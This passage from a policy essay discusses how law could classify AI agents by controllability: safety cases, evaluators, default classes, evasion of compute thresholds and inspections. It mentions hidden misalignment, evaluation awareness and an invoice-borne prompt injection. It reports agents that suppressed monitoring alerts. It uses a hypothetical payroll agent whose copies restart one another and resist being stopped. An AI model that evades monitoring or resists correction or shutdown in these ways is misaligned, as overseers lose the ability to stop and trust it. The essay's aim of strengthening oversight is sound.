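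Formal proof would remove the statistical uncertainty, but it doesn't work at the necessary scale. Researchers have proved safety properties of a small neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions, but Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. An exact method took hours to calculate how often small changes in the input caused an error in networks of about 300 neurons, and it did not finish within the 24-hour limit on slightly larger ones. A statistical method came within 1% of the exact answers in under 16 minutes.

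Levy and Perl propose that statistical method as the basis for certifying AI systems. It suits a braking system that has to recognise an obstacle, because the right answer is clear and a tester can vary the image slightly thousands of times. It suits a payroll agent less well, because there are many acceptable ways to fix a fault, and testing small variations of one request reveals little about what the agent will do on the third day of a job. The method also treats failures as random events and excludes deliberate attacks, so a certificate would not cover an attack in which a criminal hides instructions in an invoice.

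A proof about the program that revokes the agent's credentials is more feasible. It would be strong evidence for the stopping grade at any level of severity, but only if its assumptions hold. For example, a proof that covers every credential on the firm's list doesn't cover a password that the agent found in a file. The proof also doesn't show that the agent follows instructions or that the staff understand its work, so it can't support any class by itself.

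A developer would therefore have to combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, uses experience with earlier models, training experiments and behavioural tests to argue that severe hidden misalignment (a concealed tendency to act against the developer's intentions) is very unlikely. It then argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. If so, several of these arguments would weaken together, because earlier models may also have recognised their tests. Before letting an agent that could cause catastrophic harm out of Class 4, an authority should therefore require at least one well-tested safeguard that works however the model behaves, such as a cut-off on equipment the agent can't reach.

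## Who assigns the class and who bears the doubt

Someone has to read the developer's safety case and assign the system a class. The law must also specify what the system may do while the evidence is incomplete.

### Three possible assigners

The developer could assign the class, or a licensed third party or the competent authority could do it.

| | Developer | Licensed third party | Competent authority |
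|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days | Weeks or months | Months or years |
| Expertise | Knows the system best | Specialists, but few exist | Struggles to match private salaries |
| Access | Complete | What the developer allows, unless the law requires more | Can demand records and enter premises |
| Incentive | A lighter class saves money | Wants the next contract | Gets more blame for accidents than for delays |

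The speeds are rough guesses from the older regimes. Chemical suppliers can start selling within weeks, while the EU's harmonised classifications take years.

No single company knows everything needed to classify the example agent. The developer of the underlying model knows how it trained the model, but only the payroll firm knows which credentials the agent holds. Even self-classification would therefore require the two to exchange information.

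An authority has no financial interest in a light class, but it is biased toward caution. Its officials may have to answer to a parliamentary committee if they license an agent that leaves thousands of people unpaid, whereas delaying a safe agent draws a complaint from only one firm.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and makes public bodies responsible for checking what the companies disclose. The report adds that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Until it does, the state can verify less than the law intends.

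### How providers exempt themselves under Article 6

The EU's AI Act leaves the first decision to the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Under Article 6, a system is normally high-risk if its intended use appears on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The provider of a listed system can still conclude that it isn't high-risk, in four steps:

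1. The provider checks whether the system profiles people, for example by using personal data to evaluate their performance at work. A listed system that does this is always high-risk.
2. If it doesn't, the provider checks that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that one of four grounds applies. The system may do a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, look for departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human review, or prepare for an assessment.
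3. The provider documents its reasoning before selling the system, and must show it to a national authority on request.
4. The provider registers itself and the system in an EU database.

A program that copies names and dates from CVs into a spreadsheet would probably qualify for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. If an update adds a score for how well each applicant suits the job, the program profiles people and the exemption ends. But no official has to approve the exemption in advance, so the provider might keep claiming it after the update.

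Gil Gasiola's *Rebuilding the pyramid* argues that exempted systems form a separate risk level, because they carry duties that ordinary low-risk systems don't. The duties are light, but they give an authority a list of companies that have exempted themselves, so it can choose some to check. Nobody had such a list of the laboratories that received Dugway's supposedly dead anthrax.

In 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty for exempted systems. Parliament and the Council kept it in their deal of 7 May 2026, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) summarises. The final regulation, dated 8 July, also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), so there is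 no record yet of how often providers exempt themselves or how often they are wrong.

### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic has classified its own models since September 2023, when no law required it to. Its original policy set out AI Safety Levels, which paired levels of capability with the safeguards each would need. The company committed to pausing if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

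On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and stopped setting out escalating levels in advance, though it kept its existing safeguards. It argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. It also argued that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare a threshold met, because very burdensome measures or even a pause would follow. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to commitments that the company wouldn't keep, but object that Anthropic is still "grading its own homework". A legislature can't solve the incentive problem by removing the consequences, because a class without burdensome duties would achieve little.

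Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" capabilities improving at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so effective computing power that had been growing ninefold a year would have to grow 81-fold a year.

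METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's judgements about automated research. In its review of the February risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The models had become too capable for the available tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In an updated review, METR (2026) cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

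The August report came much closer to the threshold. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it still considered an overall acceleration above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold in July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

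Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", was accurate if the true factor was 1.97. But readers can't tell from it whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2, and an official would want to re-examine a company at 1.97 within weeks. A law should therefore require the estimate and its margin of error as well as the resulting class.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest model did not appear to meet the threshold, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Both statements can be true because the earlier one was about a single model and the later one was about the pace of the whole company. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, concludes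 from the published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Counting expected evidence makes sense because benchmark scores reveal a faster pace only after the research behind it is done. Expected evidence should count for controllability too. If the payroll firm plans to let the example agent release payments next month, it should have to apply now. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expects. An authority would need to see the forecast itself, in confidence if necessary.

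Anthropic's planned measures for this threshold include outside review of its risk reports, so its own declaration helps determine when it has to admit reviewers. It voluntarily let METR in earlier. Anthropic itself would like third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

### Evaluators and their clients

METR's assessment shows how much an evaluator can learn when a developer cooperates. Its staff worked on it for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. They estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

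The public has to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence, but it could describe the redacted items only in general terms, such as "forecasts of metrics for future models". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is a serious concern if faster progress is itself dangerous. But that is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, not from an authority bound to secrecy.

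The terms were worse for an earlier review of another part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back might still soften a finding without being asked. The law should give licensed evaluators a right of access and let them send their full findings to the authority, whatever the developer thinks of them.

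Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. An industry of licensed evaluators would need fees, and the usual arrangement, in which the client chooses and pays its examiner, has a poor record. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, India, that hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their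 pollution.

An AI authority could copy all three changes. Rechecking would be harder than it is for chimney emissions, where a second reading is fairly decisive, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether an agent accepted correction. Random assignment also requires enough evaluators to choose from.

There are so few specialists that many will work for both sides during their careers. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to the California agency that receives AI incident reports, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they don't show that anyone's advice was biased. But an authority could reasonably bar evaluators from joining a company for a year after assessing its systems.

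### The cost of each error

However good the evaluators are, some systems will need a class before the evidence is complete. Let *p* be the probability that a system needs the stricter of two classes. The strict choice is wrong with probability 1 − *p* and then costs C_over, the average cost of over-classification. The lenient choice is wrong with probability *p* and costs C_under. The strict class therefore has the lower expected cost when

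(1 − *p*) × C_over < *p* × C_under

which rearranges to

*p* > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If over-classifying a system is as harmful as under-classifying it, the stricter class is right only when the probability that the system needs it is above 50%. If under-classifying is fifty times as harmful, that threshold falls to 1/51, or about 2%.

Suppose an unnecessarily strict class would cost the owner of the example agent €200,000 in delays and extra staff, and an agent out of control would cost €10 million in missed wages and claims. The second cost is fifty times the first, but the 2% threshold for that ratio would apply only if every under-classified agent got out of control. If one in ten does so before somebody corrects the class, C_under is €1 million and the threshold rises to about 17%.

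Random inspections are a good way to estimate *p*. If inspectors examine 100 similar agents and find that six need the stricter class, 6% is a reasonable starting estimate for the next one. At 6%, the lenient class has an expected cost of €60,000 and the strict class €188,000, so the lenient class is better. If C_under were the full €10 million, the lenient class's expected cost would be €600,000, and the strict class would be better.

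The official can also test the system before deciding. In the second case, a test that settled the question would be worth up to €188,000, because that is the expected cost of the best choice without it. If a system is unlikely to need the stricter class and could do little harm, even a cheap test may cost more than it saves.

The formula gives a euro lost by the firm the same weight as a euro lost by an unpaid employee, although only the firm chose to run the agent. It also becomes unhelpful when the possible loss is enormous. If under-classification costs a million times as much as over-classification, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and no feasible series of tests could show that a system is below it. In the two-way table from the section on criteria, unproven control combined with catastrophic harm likewise always leads to Class 4. The law should make officials describe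 in writing how the catastrophe could plausibly happen, to stop them from using this rule against a harmless program.

### Three defaults for the example agent

The default class puts this reasoning into practice, because it determines who loses if nobody produces evidence.

| Default | The agent on its first day | If nobody produces evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Switched off, awaiting a Class 3 licence | It stays off |
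| Provisional, for 90 days | Five copies, with no access to the tax tables | It stops on day 90 |
| Lenient | All twenty copies, in Class 2 | It keeps running |

Under a strict default, the authority treats control as unproven, which puts the example agent in Class 3. Waiting costs the firm money, so it has a reason to produce good evidence quickly. An authority could also publish default classes based on visible features, much as the UN's table does for fireworks. An agent that runs unattended, holds credentials and can copy itself might start in Class 3.

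With a provisional class, the agent starts work at once under tight limits. At one action every ten seconds, five copies would take about 3.9 million actions in 90 days, giving the monitor plenty to examine. The class needs an expiry date because a firm that already has permission would otherwise gain little by finishing the tests. But by day 90, hundreds of employers may rely on the agent, and an official may hesitate to stop it. The firm should therefore have to keep enough staff to run the payroll by hand. If the firm has delivered its evidence on time and the authority is late, the agent could continue under the same limits.

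A stop drill should come before any provisional permission. The example agent would fail because its copies restart one another, so the firm would have to remove that feature first.

The lenient default would not catch the fault before registration. The firm would register the agent in Class 2 on its own word, and the authority would inspect some registered systems later. If the authority inspects a random 10% each year, the agent has a 73% chance of running for three years without an inspection. The firm's yearly drill might reveal the fault, but the firm would then have to report a result that could move the agent to a stricter class.

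Once the example agent can pass the drill, a provisional class suits it best. This class reduces both losses in the formula, because the firm can start early and a small deployment can do less damage. A strict default makes more sense where the harm could be catastrophic, and a lenient one is enough for the weather-joke program.

### Small firms and strict defaults

A €100,000 test programme adds €100 per customer for a supplier with 1,000 customers, but it may force a supplier with one customer to close. Large firms can also wait longer for a decision, and they employ people who know how to write a safety case and may have helped to draft the standard. Critics conclude that strict defaults protect established companies from competition. Anthropic's policy, too, recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work.

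Making evidence cheaper for small firms is better than exempting them, because an exemption would leave out some of the systems that most need attention, such as the wholesaler's purchasing bot. Customers of the same model could share one set of tests, and the authority could base its fees on revenue. A small firm can also reduce what it has to prove by giving its agent fewer permissions.

Lenient defaults also give large firms advantages. A company with billions in revenue can survive the lawsuit that follows an accident, and buyers who can't judge control tend to choose a famous name. An official certificate would let an unknown supplier show that its agent stops when told. Even so, a payroll firm that uses a leading developer's model will probably find most of the test file ready, while a competitor that uses a small laboratory's model has to wait. The authority could publish waiting times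 by firm size to show legislators how large this advantage is.

### Appeals

The court case over the Commission's 2019 classification of titanium dioxide lasted until 2025, and few AI systems stay in use that long. Before going to court, an operator should be able to submit new tests and have the decision reviewed within perhaps 30 days by officials who did not make it. Courts could then decide whether the authority had followed the law and considered every relevant factor. The strict class should stay in force during the review and any court case, unless the new evidence brings *p* below the threshold.

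Quick reviews also justify stricter defaults. If a mistaken strict class lasts three months instead of a year, it might cost the payroll firm €50,000 instead of €200,000. With C_under at €1 million, the threshold falls from about 17% to about 5%, so an agent with a 6% chance of needing the strict class should now get it.

If only operators can appeal, officials will learn that only strict decisions cause them extra work. The law should therefore let others request a stricter class, including the operator's engineers, its customers and rival suppliers. Rivals might use this to harass a competitor, so the authority could require specific evidence, such as a log showing that an agent kept working after a stop order.

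## How developers could escape a higher class, and rules that would stop them

An operator that wants a lower class can appeal, or it can change the system, the paperwork or the country of registration. Some of these changes are welcome, such as withdrawing an agent's permission to make payments. A change is evasion if it lowers the class without reducing the possible harm or making people better able to stop or correct the system.

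### The compute lines in EU and US law

Training compute is the most useful example because legislatures have already set numerical thresholds for it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. California set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and New York and Illinois now use the same figure (Maldonado, *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*).

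| | EU AI Act | California's frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Effect of crossing it | A presumption, which the provider can rebut by showing that the model is weaker than the most advanced ones | The model is a "frontier model" |
| Models below the line | The Commission can designate them individually | Outside the law |
| Who can move the line | The Commission | The legislature |

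California's law already blocks two simple evasions. Its definition, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, counts the computing operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer therefore can't stay under the compute threshold by training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and adding another 3 × 10^25 a week later, because the total is 1.2 × 10^26. The law also combines the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large developer can't get below the $500 million revenue threshold by moving the model to a small subsidiary.

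Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. If the large model took 3 × 10^26 operations and the small one 2 × 10^25, California's wording seems to count only the second figure for the small model, because the small model is new and not a modification of the large one. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 removed them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) adds that there is no standard method for deciding which activities count. A developer close to the threshold could choose whichever method gave the lower total.

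The best-known case in AI of designing a product to stay below a legal threshold concerns chips. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of powerful chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. By November, Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut to 400. This was legal, and Nvidia was open about it. A year later, the US government dropped the speed criterion and restricted the A800. It also limited performance relative to a chip's area, so that buyers could not reach the restricted performance by combining many small chips.

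A law can discourage this by letting the authority designate systems below the line. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists this power among the differences between EU and US law. The power creates uncertainty for honest developers, since a company planning a small training run can't be sure which duties will follow. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, the legislature requires it to consider whether developers can tell in advance if they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A power to designate does badly on the first two. The authority could reduce the uncertainty by publishing its criteria and giving designated developers a few months to comply.

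### A line that technical progress has overtaken

A strong model can fall below a threshold even if its developer was not trying to avoid the law. For example, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes a further remark that many had used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply in the thread points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. If so, the company remains a frontier developer in California. According to the National Law Review, a developer must publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, but Anthropic would not have to do so for its smaller models.

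The evidence suggests that the compute threshold is becoming obsolete, not that developers are gaming it. A developer trying to escape the law would tend to stop just short of the threshold, as van makers do at 3,500 kilograms. Training runs far below it suggest that the developer didn't need more compute, and using less saves money whatever the law requires. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the change to rapid algorithmic progress. Anthropic has not published the compute figure for each model, so outsiders can't check whether any of them cluster just under the threshold, but an authority could demand the figures.

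If training efficiency tripled every year, a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2025 would take 4 × 10^25 in 2026, 1.3 × 10^25 in 2027 and 4.4 × 10^24 in 2028. A model just as capable and just as hard to control would fall below the American threshold after one year and below the European one after three.

Meanwhile, cheaper computing lets more companies train models above the same threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by 2030. Both forecasts may be too high if other developers have economised on computing as Anthropic has. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. But raising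 it would exempt even more of the efficient models, and lowering it would bring in many ordinary ones.

Legislators need a way to replace the criterion here, because a rule against evasion doesn't help when nobody has evaded anything. California's statute, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises that models behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks. Yet the legislature removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions by regulation when it narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Department of Technology can now only recommend a change. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, would let a commission adjust the compute threshold. It also lists other measures of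 size, such as research spending above $500 million and more than 500 AI staff, which a large company would find harder to keep low.

A new proxy can fail in the same way as the old one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit based only on loss would not have reflected that improvement, and Kaplan warns that it could push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would instead combine tests of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring and its role in developing new systems.

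*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that compute should be used only to pick out models for closer examination. A controllability law should use it the same way. Compute could determine which developers must hand over test results, while the class itself would depend on how well people control the deployed system.

### Splitting one system into several products

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers responded by making several smaller deposits, so Congress made it a crime to break up a transaction to avoid the report. An AI operator could similarly try to avoid a higher class by registering the parts of one system as separate products.

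The payroll firm might divide the example agent into four parts. The planner and the coder would still finish their current task before accepting a correction, so their control grade would be 3. The classes come from the two-way table in the illustrative scheme.

| Registered product | What it does | Worst control grade | Severity | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Reads fault reports and writes instructions | 3 | Minor | 1 |
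| Coder | Writes code in a closed workspace | 3 | Limited | 2 |
| Releaser | Installs finished code in the live payroll service | 1 | Serious | 1 |
| Watchdog | Restarts any of the others that goes silent | 4 | Minor | 1 |
| All four together | Maintains the payroll service unattended | 4 | Serious | 3 |

No single product is above Class 2, so the firm needs no licence. But the four products together do what the original agent did, and the watchdog still prevents anyone from stopping all four.

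An aggregation rule would treat products as one system if the same operator runs them and one can start another, instruct it or use its permissions. The inspector would then grade the four products together, and the firm would be back in Class 3.

This rule would also affect operators who aren't trying to escape a higher class. For example, an accountant might have an email assistant that can create tasks for a bookkeeping assistant from another supplier. The accountant would have to test the two together, and neither supplier could say in advance which class its product would end up in. The rule could treat products as separate wherever a person has to approve what passes between them. The accountant could then keep the two assistants separate by reading and approving each task before the bookkeeping assistant starts on it.

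Splitting a system can also improve control. Security engineers recommend giving each program only the permissions it needs, so that a fault in one can't spread. If the payroll firm removed the watchdog and had an employee approve every release, the parts would be easier to stop and could do less harm. The inspector should give the firm credit for that, even if it made the change to get a lighter class.

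### Restricted versions and later additions

An AI supplier could submit a restricted version of its system for classification, then let customers remove the restrictions. Some sellers of electric bicycles do something similar. In the EU, an electric bicycle is exempt from motor vehicle rules if its motor is weak enough and stops assisting at 25 kilometres per hour. These sellers supply bicycles that meet the speed limit when sold but go faster once the owner changes a setting.

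The payroll firm could have the inspector test one copy of the example agent, with automatic restarting switched off and no access to the live payroll service. That version belongs in Class 1 because its worst control grade is 2 and its severity is limited. If an engineer turns restarting back on a week later, adds the cloud credentials and starts nineteen more copies, the firm will be running a Class 3 system under a Class 1 certificate.

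Two rules would prevent this. The first would limit a system's certificate to the tools, permissions and number of copies that the inspector tested. A system that exceeded those limits would fall back into the default class. The second would require the inspector to test every foreseeable configuration, meaning any that the supplier documents, sells or knows its customers commonly use. For example, if the agent's manual explains how to switch on restarting, the inspector would have to test the agent with restarting on.

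Limiting the certificate would slow down developers who update their products every week. To reduce the delay, an authority could approve a range of future changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical devices that use AI. Testing foreseeable configurations would be difficult because a product with ten optional features has 1,024 possible combinations. The inspector would probably test only the most dangerous combination, and a customer who wanted the plain version would have to meet the duties that apply to the dangerous one. The supplier could avoid this by locking a feature until the customer holds a certificate that covers it.

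The EU already has rules on who is responsible for an AI system after someone modifies it. Under an indicative criterion in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much compute the original took and the original poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

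Setting the threshold at a third of the original model's training compute spares thousands of companies that make small adjustments, but compute is a poor measure of how a modification affects control. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. A company might train the model to ignore corrections with 10^22 operations, which is 2,000 times less. Giving the model a password takes no training. Companies could also make several modifications, each just under the threshold, unless the authority adds them together.

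The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems is better suited to controllability. Anyone who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A controllability law could instead count an unforeseen modification as substantial if it affects any of the six control grades or the severity. Developers would then have to examine each unplanned change, including many that turn out not to matter.

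### Research previews and internal use

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", and it had an estimated 100 million users within about two months. The label gave OpenAI no legal advantage, so this wasn't evasion. But if previews were exempt from classification, a developer could keep a popular product in preview for years. The AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which could tempt a company to describe the AI systems that do its own engineering as an experiment.

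Developers can also use a system only internally, as with the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident. The California Legislature partly anticipated this problem by requiring large developers to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use to the state. State officials now want to go further, with independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

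The law should apply as soon as a system can act outside a closed test environment, whatever its developer calls it. A university group that lets a prototype sort the group's email would then have to register the prototype. For a harmless prototype in Class 1, registration would require little more than keeping a record.

### Friendly evaluators and lenient countries

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary opinion on a security and then pay for the most favourable rating. AI developers could shop for evaluators in the same way. Assigning evaluators at random would prevent this, provided that only the assigned evaluator's result counted. A developer should also have to report any evaluation that it cancels before the end, since it may have expected a bad result. Developers would lose the convenience of working with an evaluator who already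 knows their systems, and might have to explain the same product to a new team every year.

California is building part of the necessary framework. One recent law provides for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and another creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Legislators could also copy a term from METR's agreement with Anthropic. Under that term, the developer could remove confidential details from the published assessment, but the evaluator could disclose that details had been removed and whether any findings depended significantly on them.

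A developer can choose its country as well as its evaluator. Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries with light rules, and port authorities respond by inspecting foreign ships when they dock. The AI Act can similarly apply to a foreign provider if people use the system's output in the EU. A controllability law could apply wherever a system acts on local computers, accounts or people. A small developer with customers in twelve countries might then need twelve classifications, unless the authorities recognised one another's certificates. Each authority should be able to stop recognising certificates from a country that certifies almost everything.

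### Weights that others complete

A developer can also publish only a model's weights, which do nothing by themselves, and leave others to connect them to a harness. A harness is software that lets a model operate a computer. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw as examples, and notes that the models people connect to them are not always frontier models.

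California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to take precautions against critical harm from their models and from derivatives of those models. A narrower rule would classify published weights together with any harness that the developer funds, recommends or knows to be in common use on the day of release. Anyone who later assembles a more dangerous combination would be responsible for it as the operator.

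Even the narrower rule would burden honest developers more than any of the other rules, because they can't recall published weights or lock a feature. Some would stop publishing models that universities and small firms rely on. The rule would also leave a gap that no wording of the definition could close, because an authority may never find an anonymous person who assembles an agent at home and runs it on rented servers abroad.

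### A general clause against circumvention

Developers will find ways to escape a higher class that nobody thought of when the law was written. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, addresses this kind of problem with a general clause that forbids companies to divide up their services by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means to get around its numerical thresholds.

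A controllability law could let the authority disregard any arrangement that lowers a system's class without improving control or reducing the possible harm. An inspector could test the arrangement's effects without having to prove the developer's motive. The authority would need evidence of intent only if it wanted to punish the developer as well as correct the class. An email that says "keep the four registrations separate so we don't need a licence" would be good evidence, but a firm with competent lawyers would probably avoid putting that in writing.

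The clause would make the law less predictable for everyone. A start-up might separate two products because different teams built them, and learn a year later that the authority regards them as one system. Tax authorities in many countries reduce this problem by giving binding rulings in advance. An AI authority could do the same. The start-up could then describe its design, ask how the authority would classify it, and rely on the answer as long as the description stayed accurate.

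## Licences, inspection, reclassification and penalties

Once an authority has decided a system's class, duties can apply when a developer trains the model, when a company uses the system internally, and when it releases the system to customers. The table below extends the illustrative four-class scheme to each of these stages.

| Class | Before training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
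| 1 | No duties | Keep a record of the system | Keep a list of customers |
| 2 | No duties | Register, and hold yearly stop drills | Give customers a tested stop procedure |
| 3 | Tell the authority which permissions the system will have and how secure the test environment is | Obtain a licence | Obtain a licence that covers every foreseeable configuration |
| 4 | Obtain approval of the test environment | Closed tests only, with live monitoring | Prohibited |

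Before training there is no system to test, so duties at that stage have to depend on a forecast. A developer could state the strictest class it expects the finished system to need, and the authority could use training compute to decide which developers must file one. Some forecasts will be too low, but even a rough one gives the authority a reason to inspect the test environment before a dangerous model runs there. For the example agent, the developer of the underlying model would file the forecast, and the payroll firm's duties would begin with internal use.

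A Class 3 licence would set operating limits, as an explosives licence does. It would specify the model version, permissions and number of copies that the inspector tested, and name the employees who may order a stop. It should also set a maximum time for noticing a failure, because being able to stop an agent in 60 seconds is of little use if nobody notices the failure for a week.

### What an inspector would look at

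The inspector should visit the payroll firm unannounced, because American pathogen laboratories tended to cut back their work before announced inspections.

To check the logs, the inspector picks a day at random and asks the cloud provider, rather than the firm, for a record of what the agent did. Actions missing from the firm's own monitoring log suggest that the monitor is broken or that the agent interfered with it. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

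To check permissions, the inspector lists every credential that works on the day of the inspection and compares the list with the licence. Any credential not on the licence puts the agent outside its certificate, even if an engineer added it for one urgent repair and forgot to remove it.

The inspector also chooses the hour of a stop drill and asks whoever is on duty to carry it out, rather than the engineer who wrote the procedure. Staffing records show whether someone is usually on duty. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post permanently staffed takes at least five people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A firm with three names on its rota must be relying on people who are on call at home, and the inspector should measure how long they take to reach a keyboard. Small firms could share a night service, as shops share alarm companies.

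### What three states already require

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois follow the same template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Developers that exceed both 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

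| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the deadlines for reporting safety incidents. In California and Illinois, a developer has 24 hours to report if people are in imminent danger. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law.

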